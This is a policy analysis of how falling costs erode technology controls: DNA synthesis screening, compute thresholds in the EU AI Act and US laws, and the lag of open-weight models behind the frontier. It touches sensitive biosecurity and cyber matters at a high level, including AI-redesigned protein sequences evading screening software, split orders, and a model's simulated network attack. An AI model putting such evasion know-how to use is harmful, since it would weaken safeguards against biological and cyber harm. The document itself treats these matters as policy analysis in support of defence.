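In October 2025, a Microsoft-led study in *Science* revealed a different weakness. Screening software looks for similarity to known sequences, but proteins with different sequences can sometimes do the same job. The team used openly available AI tools to generate more than 76,000 DNA sequences from 72 dangerous proteins, and commercial screening software was poor at recognising the altered versions. The researchers told industry groups confidentially before publishing, and some software makers then repaired or rebuilt their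 systems. Detection rose to about 97 percent of the potentially functional versions, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*.

The team never made any of the proteins in that study, so nobody knows how many would have worked. IFP reports that when researchers altered a few harmless proteins in a similar way, the results did not reliably keep their function. Counting the missed sequences therefore overstates the danger, at least for the 2023 AI tools the team used. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design, and the Harvard geneticist George Church have warned of a harder problem. AI can design proteins with little or no resemblance to any natural protein, and a similarity search may miss them.

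Some developers are therefore building software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. IFP considers this less urgent for now than getting more companies to screen, because a buyer doesn't need AI to get a dangerous sequence from a provider that doesn't screen.

### Providers outside the system

IFP counts about 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with 33 percent in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. In 2017 the IGSC estimated that its members had about 80 percent of global commercial capacity. This figure overstates coverage, because the number of providers that screen matters more than their share of capacity. A buyer looking for a careless provider needs only one.

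With the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, IFP's authors modelled how much protection partial coverage gives. A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose that a share *c* of providers screen, that their checks catch a dangerous order with probability *e*, and that a caught buyer is stopped for good with probability *r*, either by the police or by fear of them. If the buyer otherwise tries again with a provider chosen at random, the chance of eventual success is

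P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

With *e* at 90 percent and *r* at 50 percent, the buyer succeeds 90 percent of the time when a fifth of providers screen, 71 percent when half do, and 44 percent when four-fifths do. Each additional provider that screens lowers the buyer's chances by more as coverage grows. If nobody follows up on refused orders, *r* is zero and P is 1, so refusals alone only delay a persistent buyer. These values of *e* and *r* are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of either.

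In IFP's fuller model, screening gives almost no protection when few providers do it, but the benefit rises quickly once 50 to 60 percent do. IFP set a target of 80 percent by 2030. The model assumes that buyers can't easily tell which providers screen, so IFP opposes publishing lists of those that do.

The target will be hard to reach in countries that have no rules. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

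Even if every company screens, a customer can split an order among several providers, each of which sees only its own part, which may look harmless. Detecting split orders requires companies to share information that they would normally keep from competitors. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a safe harbour, or legal protection for firms that share such information. Work on an industry clearinghouse is at an early stage.

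Short strands are harder to screen than gene-length DNA because up to five times as many companies make them and they contain less information for software to recognise. Some screening tools can check strands as short as 30 bases with few false alarms. Monrad and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new methods of assembling genomes have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. Their opinion carries extra weight because they work at Sentinel Bio, which has long promoted screening.

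### Benchtop synthesizers

When a laboratory uses a benchtop synthesizer, no provider sees the sequence. Such machines have existed since the 1980s, but most made strands of only up to about 50 bases. Newer ones use enzymes and can reach about 120 bases without hazardous chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association. Few laboratories have the newer machines so far. Their spread would threaten screening more than another fall in the price of mail-order DNA would.

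Export rules cover synthesizers that can make pieces of DNA longer than 1,500 bases, far longer than these machines can make. Like the old supercomputer limits, this limit depends on a machine's performance and applies only when the machine crosses a border. Some manufacturers have reported breaking the rules without realising it. Resale is another weakness, because checking the first buyer doesn't screen later ones.

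The alternative is to build the check into the synthesizer, which can send each sequence to a screening service and start only if the sequence is approved. Modern cryptography makes screening possible even on a machine with no internet connection. IFP expects that working with manufacturers on this now will be far easier than modifying thousands of machines later. Yet Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, as far as they could tell, no one worked full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

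### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The policy again applies to people and organisations that receive federal life-science funding, but it no longer relies on companies' own declarations. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening systems, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run test attacks on screeners and suppliers. Suppliers must check every order of 50 bases or more, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

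The rules for benchtop machines changed most. The 2024 framework covered their sale, and the new policy also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Laboratories that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the date the 2024 framework had set for the 50-base minimum.

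Scientists cautiously welcomed the policy, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Esvelt said the policy would make misuse harder but worried about buyers who divide orders into short pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new synthesizers. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones.

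The policy also creates a public list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Universities need the list to know where they may buy, but IFP had warned against this kind of list five months earlier because it helps someone narrow the search for a supplier that doesn't screen. A law that applied to every supplier would largely remove this conflict between universities' needs and security within the United States, since a company missing from the list could not legally sell there.

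### The bills in Congress

Two bills would extend screening to customers who receive no federal funding. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither had become law by early December.

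S. 3741 would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a summary from a group that supports the bill, says the rules would cover sequences, customers and split orders. Auditors would test the companies, and violations would bring fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years, so the law, unlike the encryption and supercomputer limits, would have a way to keep up with technology.

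Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. An open letter of 3 June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI and IFP organised the letter, so it is not independent of the campaign for the bill.

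One objection to the bill is that it would raise the price of research and protect large companies, which already screen, from smaller rivals. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that requiring all providers to screen would put them on equal terms and spread the cost of screening tools over more users. This is convincing for sequence checks, which are nearly free, but less convincing for customer checks, where manual work has deterred small providers. Whether the argument holds for customer checks depends largely on whether regulators accept automated ones.

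The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that compulsory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefits come from avoiding pandemics, so the estimate depends on how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is and how often screening would prevent one. There is no historical record from which to estimate either.

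Other critics want the bill to go further. It covers the sale of a benchtop synthesizer but not what the owner makes with it, a gap the November policy closes only for federally funded buyers. It directs NIST to study software that predicts what a sequence does, but doesn't require anyone to use it. Under the bill, the department or an independent body "may" maintain the system for spotting divided orders. Critics read this as making the system optional, although it could also mean that only the choice of operator is open. Congress could fix all three problems by amending the bill, and none is a reason to prefer voluntary screening.

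A more basic objection is that someone could avoid synthetic DNA altogether. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and IFP considers live pathogens about as important to control as synthetic DNA. Supporters accept this and present screening as one safeguard among several. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

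Opinions also differ on what states should do while Congress deliberates. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. An article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, praises California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to evade. The open letter also favors a national standard but encourages states to adopt requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

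### Europe, Britain and the reach of national law

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, though it otherwise mostly loosens regulation. The United Kingdom issued voluntary screening guidance for providers and customers in October 2024 and says it will consider making screening compulsory. New Zealand has a bill with screening requirements. China matters at least as much, because it has more providers of gene-length DNA than any other country, and IFP reports that leading Chinese companies have taken significant steps on screening.

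Large customers in one country can also raise screening standards in another without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. It did so under the 2024 framework, before the government had fully put it into effect. This does nothing about providers that have no such customers.

### Which parts have lasted?

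Updatable lists have lasted best. The consortium revised its protocol in 2017, federal officials widened their guidance in 2023, and software makers responded to the *Science* study before its publication. Updating a list of dangerous sequences extends control to those that providers had missed, whereas each increase in the supercomputer limit gave up some control. Someone still has to keep the lists current, however, and under the November policy NIST's duties depend on available funding.

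Customer checks have also held up, since they don't depend on recognising the sequence. An AI-redesigned protein may get past the screening software, but the buyer still has to identify themselves, and a manufacturer can ask the same of anyone buying a synthesizer. A qualified scientist with bad intentions may still pass these checks. Records help because investigators can use them to trace an order that seemed harmless when the provider shipped it.

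Sequence checks are more fragile because they work only while most customers depend on a fairly small number of providers. Most still do, despite a 300-fold fall in price, because long, accurate DNA is difficult to make and few laboratories can match a specialist company. Better ways of joining short strands, or benchtop machines that produce longer ones, could change this even if prices stopped falling. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

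## In what ways do training-compute thresholds go out of date?

Falling costs give officials reason to raise a training-compute threshold, because ordinary models cross it as budgets grow, and also to lower it, because better methods let developers train dangerous models below it. The threshold is a single number, so they can't do both. By contrast, officials can add to a list of dangerous DNA sequences whenever scientists discover a new danger.

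### The European rules

The European Union uses two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Every provider of such a model has basic duties, including complying with copyright law. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider also has stricter duties on testing, reporting and security.

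The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. With that notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

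The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months. This is much quicker than amending the Act. But no formula updates the threshold automatically, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. A recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically has not led to a change, and the AI Act Service Desk still gave 10^25 in its text of 27 July 2026.

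The Act also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold and cheaper computing as a reason to raise it. To account for both developments, the Commission would first have to decide what the threshold is for.

### The state laws and the 2023 order

Three American states have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act date from late 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315, which mirrors the other two, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

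California's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Any developer who trains a model above that threshold must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois law also combines a $500 million revenue threshold with a compute threshold. It requires large companies to write risk frameworks and undergo annual independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

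From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them, which is slower than the European procedure. The revenue test partly compensates, since a better training method doesn't reduce a company's revenue. It also spares small firms the heaviest duties if the compute threshold becomes too low. But revenue comes only after a product sells, so the test could miss a new laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers.

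The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers had to tell the federal government about planned or current training above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous behaviour. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. The Commerce Department could easily update these numbers without going to Congress, but they were also easy to abolish, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

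### More models above the threshold

By mid-2025, a little over two years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. In 2024, developers announced about two models a month above that threshold, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

That was already more than some experts think a regulator should cover. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) provides the projections for 10^26.

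| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33 | Count by Epoch AI |
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast by Kumar and Manning |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) | Forecast by Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | About 235 (61 to 528) | Forecast by Epoch AI |

These are running totals that include old models, so a regulator's workload at any one time would be smaller. But Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants once. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, are a single entry, though a regulator might want to examine them separately.

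The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP may be too high. Epoch AI's median projection assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6× a year. Growth at that rate from Grok-3's size in February 2025 would have brought the largest run to nearly 7 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Participants in recent public debate put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which also suggests slower growth. Slower growth would delay the crowding of models above a fixed threshold by some years but would not prevent it.

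Epoch AI estimates that Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold and about half as much as GPT-4. The estimate is based on the model's size and training data, and is rough enough that Metabrain might be under the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If Metabrain is over the threshold and Aramco offered it in Europe, the law would therefore presume that it was among the most capable models in the world. The law would not presume this of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, which beat GPT-4 with about a third of Metabrain's compute. Aramco could contest the presumption, but it would have to show from Metabrain's capabilities that the model was an exception.

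### Dangerous models below the threshold

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, using its power to classify models by their capabilities or impact. But this power covers only general-purpose models, and a protein designer does not obviously meet the Commission's test, which is whether a model can generate language, images or video. The revoked American order avoided this problem with a separate threshold for biology, which ESM3 exceeded by a factor of ten.

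ESM3 is a useful example even if it turns out to be fairly safe. The general threshold came from experience with large language models, but a specialised model can become advanced in one dangerous field with much less compute. A lower threshold for that field deals with this problem at first, though it will also go out of date.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that some of its best releases were also trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If California counts operations the same way, those releases fall below its threshold. The law would still apply to Anthropic if it has trained even one model above 10^26, which the disclosure leaves open, but Anthropic would not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model when it releases one below the threshold. The European threshold may well cover these releases, since it is ten times lower. California's higher threshold spares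 more small developers but misses efficient models from a leading one.

### What the count leaves out

A FLOP total is most informative about pre-training, the stage that scaling laws describe. Later stages take little compute but can add a lot of ability. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14 percent. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5× to 20× increase in training compute. For example, a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1 percent more for fine-tuning totals 6.06 × 10^24 FLOP, but with those improvements it could perform like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP without them.

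Heim and Koessler nevertheless wanted regulators to count only pre-training, because the extra compute was too small to change the total much and different companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The AI Act's recitals, by contrast, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim has since moved closer to the Act's position. In a 2025 study, Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of a released model. By then, developers had begun to use more compute for reinforcement learning and other later stages, and Erben and colleagues say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

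Counting compute from the later stages of training makes the total more complete, but the total still doesn't track a model's ability as it once did. An operation used in post-training may add far more ability than one used in pre-training, yet the law counts both equally.

Fine-tuning by another company raises the separate problem of deciding when a modified model is a new one. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For an original model exactly at the 10^25 threshold, that would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Thomson* (2026), which describes retraining an existing model for national use, reports about 4.6 × 10^23, roughly a seventh of that. Most fine-tuning uses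 much less. The rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but compute is a poor guide to whether an adaptation has made a model more dangerous, because changing what a model will do can take very few operations.

When a model is distilled from a stronger one, the European recitals count the compute used to generate the stronger model's outputs toward the new model's training compute, because it is synthetic data generation. They don't mention the much larger amount used to train the stronger model, though the distilled model's ability depends on it. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller version of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose. That classification keeps the basic duties in place, but it doesn't by itself put the smaller version above the systemic-risk threshold.

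*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in the revoked American order includes inference compute. The amount a user pays for varies by request and can raise a model's ability after release, when the training total is already final. A provider can't report this amount in advance the way it can report a planned training run.

When a company keeps its training compute secret, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. For models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because extra inference compute may change the relationship between scores and training compute. For the same reason, regulators can't safely infer a reasoning model's ability from its training compute. Epoch AI thinks the smaller reasoning models, including o3-mini and o4-mini,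 probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Even the operations that do count are uncertain. Developers can calculate them from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the running time in seconds, *H* a chip's top speed in FLOP per second and *U* the share of that speed it actually achieves. The choice of *U* matters. Thomson's developers measured it separately for each stage and got a total 2.2 times as high as they would have by assuming 30 percent throughout. Their model was far below the threshold either way, but for one nearby, the same choice could decide whether the extra duties apply. Regulators usually have only the company's own figure.

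### Do fixed numbers fail?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that existing thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely add or subtract until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests score answers. Even if they are right, a regulator needs to know when a model will succeed at a dangerous task, and a smooth curve of average error doesn't show that.

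Hooker also points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the numbers in the names are parameters in billions, while thresholds are set in training operations. Llama has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on over four times as much text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23. That is about a fivefold reduction in compute rather than a twentyfold one, which is still fast for seven months. At the time, Hooker led a research laboratory at Cohere, which makes some of the small models the essay praises.

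In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, spring 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with American bank regulation, which gets stricter as banks grow. That works tolerably well because banks want to grow, whereas compute is a cost that companies try to cut even without a legal incentive. Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold, the law covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, much of the industry ends up under government oversight.

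Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds. They want to use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for testing.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that critics' alternatives would be harder on small firms. Without a cheap first filter, a government looking for dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that almost certainly lack them. The essay appeared in autumn 2024, soon after California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a compute threshold and questioned whether regulation should depend on one. A year later, he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

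This reply answers Hooker's objection that compute can't measure risk, since a first filter doesn't have to. It is a weaker answer to Ball, because the filter also has to catch the models that need testing. Transformer assumes that new dangers will appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it is less safe now that GPT-5 has outperformed GPT-4.5 with what was probably less training compute, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. Transformer suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or extending the rules to any model as capable as those above the threshold, and admits that the latter is "a bit of a fudge".

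The two sides also consider different periods. Transformer's essay defends thresholds as a way to notice a dangerous ability when it first emerges, and deliberately leaves aside whether the number should later go up or down. Ball asks about the later period, when many developers can reproduce that ability cheaply. A threshold can give useful early warning of an ability without helping to deal with its subsequent spread.

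### The 10^25 line in Anthropic's draft bill

The dispute returned in October 2026 over a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the confidential text and that a company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

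David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 17 October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November he repeated the objection and argued that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals. Leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

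Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and the forecasts support the worry that more companies will cross it, but not that "most of Silicon Valley" will. The upper end of Kumar and Manning's range is 306 models by the end of 2028, and companies that train at this scale usually release several, so the number of companies would be smaller. A start-up that adapts someone else's model uses far less compute. The harm to companies that do cross the threshold also depends on what the law requires of them. TechSpot reports that under the draft the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

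Safety advocates attacked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it in response to them, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Measuring danger and finding the largest developers

A threshold stops working as a measure of danger before it stops working as a way to find the largest developers. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes D₀ FLOP today and that this falls by a factor *g* each year, while the largest training run, now L₀, grows by a factor *s*. After *t* years, the ratio between them is

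L(t) / D(t) = (L₀ / D₀) × (gs)^t

A threshold has to fall with D to keep catching the dangerous ability and rise with L to keep singling out the leaders. A single number can't do both for long, because the ratio of L to D grows by a factor of *g* × *s* each year. For *g*, the factor by which D falls each year, the older estimate is 3 and Ho's best guess is 10. For *s*, the factor by which L grows each year, Epoch AI's projection uses 4.6, while growth from Grok-3 to a run of 10^27 FLOP in November 2026 would be only about 1.6 a year. Together, these estimates imply that the ratio grows between about 5× and 46× a year.

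Lowering the threshold as dangerous capabilities come to require less compute soon becomes impractical. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as it found above 10^25. The true number is probably much higher, because smaller models get less publicity. Testing them all would burden the small firms and universities that a compute threshold is supposed to spare.

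It is easier to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run, although about 235 will have passed 10^26 by then. A regulator who kept raising the threshold would cover few models, mostly from companies that could afford to comply. The threshold would still miss leading models that needed unusually little compute, as may already have happened with some of Anthropic's.

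Raising the threshold also fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models at the time. By that standard, a model that only matches GPT-4 no longer needs special scrutiny. But it can still do as much harm as GPT-4 could in 2023, unless society's defenses have improved since then.

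## Do falling costs let smaller developers catch up with the leaders?

Falling costs let smaller developers match today's best AI abilities, often within a year or two, but by then the leaders have usually built better models. Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months. Whether the leaders' advantage makes anyone safer depends on the kind of harm a control is meant to prevent.

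### What cheaper training does for each developer

Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual or academic group. Each has a fixed budget and benefits equally from better chips and methods. At first, none can train a model with ability X. Through what is called the access effect, one round of improvements lets the large company train such a model, another lets the smaller company do so, and eventually the individual or academic group can too.

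The performance effect operates at the same time, so the large company's budget also buys a better model after each round. When the smaller company reaches X, the large one may already have a more dangerous ability, Y. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach dangerous abilities first. Governments can prepare during what Pilz and colleagues call the "critical period", the time before malicious or careless developers can reproduce such an ability. They lose part of this time if the leader doesn't test its model thoroughly and learns only after release what the model can do.

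Falling costs can greatly widen access even without a dramatic invention. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year.

### A hundredfold difference in budget

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $10 million, and neither budget changes. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the follower reaches the leader's present ability when (1.5*g*)^t = 100. The wait in years is

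t = ln 100 / ln(1.5g)

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Yearly fall in cost (1.5g) | Follower's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (older pre-training estimate) | 4.5× | 37 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 15× | 20 months |
| 16× (median catch-up rate) | 24× | 17 months |
| 60× (weighted mean catch-up rate) | 90× | 12 months |

If the leader benefits from the same savings, its effective compute also grows a hundredfold during the wait, so the follower is still a hundred times behind. Because ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, this constant ratio means a roughly constant gap in ability.

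The last two rows need more care because the rates in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measure catch-up progress, and the leader's own methods may improve more slowly. If the leader's methods improve 3× a year while the follower catches up at 16× a year, the leader will have only about nine times its original effective compute when the follower reaches the leader's starting point. The lead shrinks a lot, but the follower may not overtake the leader at the same pace, because part of its progress comes from copying.

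Leaders can lengthen the wait by spending more. If the leader doubles its budget every year and the follower doesn't, the follower still reaches the leader's current ability in 20 months at Ho's rate, but it waits 23 months for the ability that the leader reaches a year from now.

### Relative advantage and absolute danger

In some contests, success depends on being better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading and law, where a small advantage can bring a large reward. Military competition is partly similar. A control that keeps a rival's compute at a tenth of the leader's can preserve the leader's advantage even as both sides' models improve each year, provided both get the improvements in methods and the ratio holds.

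Other harms depend on a model's absolute level of ability. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs a model that is good enough, and that model is just as useful to them if a better one exists elsewhere. Limiting such a person to a hundredth of the leader's budget only delays them by the times in the table. After that, the control no longer prevents them from getting that ability, even if it still maintains the hundredfold gap.

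Heim and Pilz say in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible developers' access to compute.

Cyberattacks fall between the two cases. A defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker does, so relative ability matters. But an attacker with a fixed level of skill can still break into any system whose owner hasn't made the repairs.

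### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

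Other estimates use different tests. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, included some unpublished tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

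| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General (average since January) | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |

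Estimates of the lag vary largely because they use different tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. The model scored 90 percent on a public science test, close to the 96 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on an unpublished programming test it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. All the figures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

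The gap shows no clear trend. On those 17 benchmarks, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. On hacking, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the difference in ability can grow if the leaders' progress speeds up.

A model can also be far behind the leaders and still be dangerous. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind on cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It was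 also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It could not use any of them to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so with about 20.

Yet K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, but the attack would have taken human experts about 20 hours. Although K3 was months behind the leaders, it could already harm a poorly defended organisation.

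### A five-month head start

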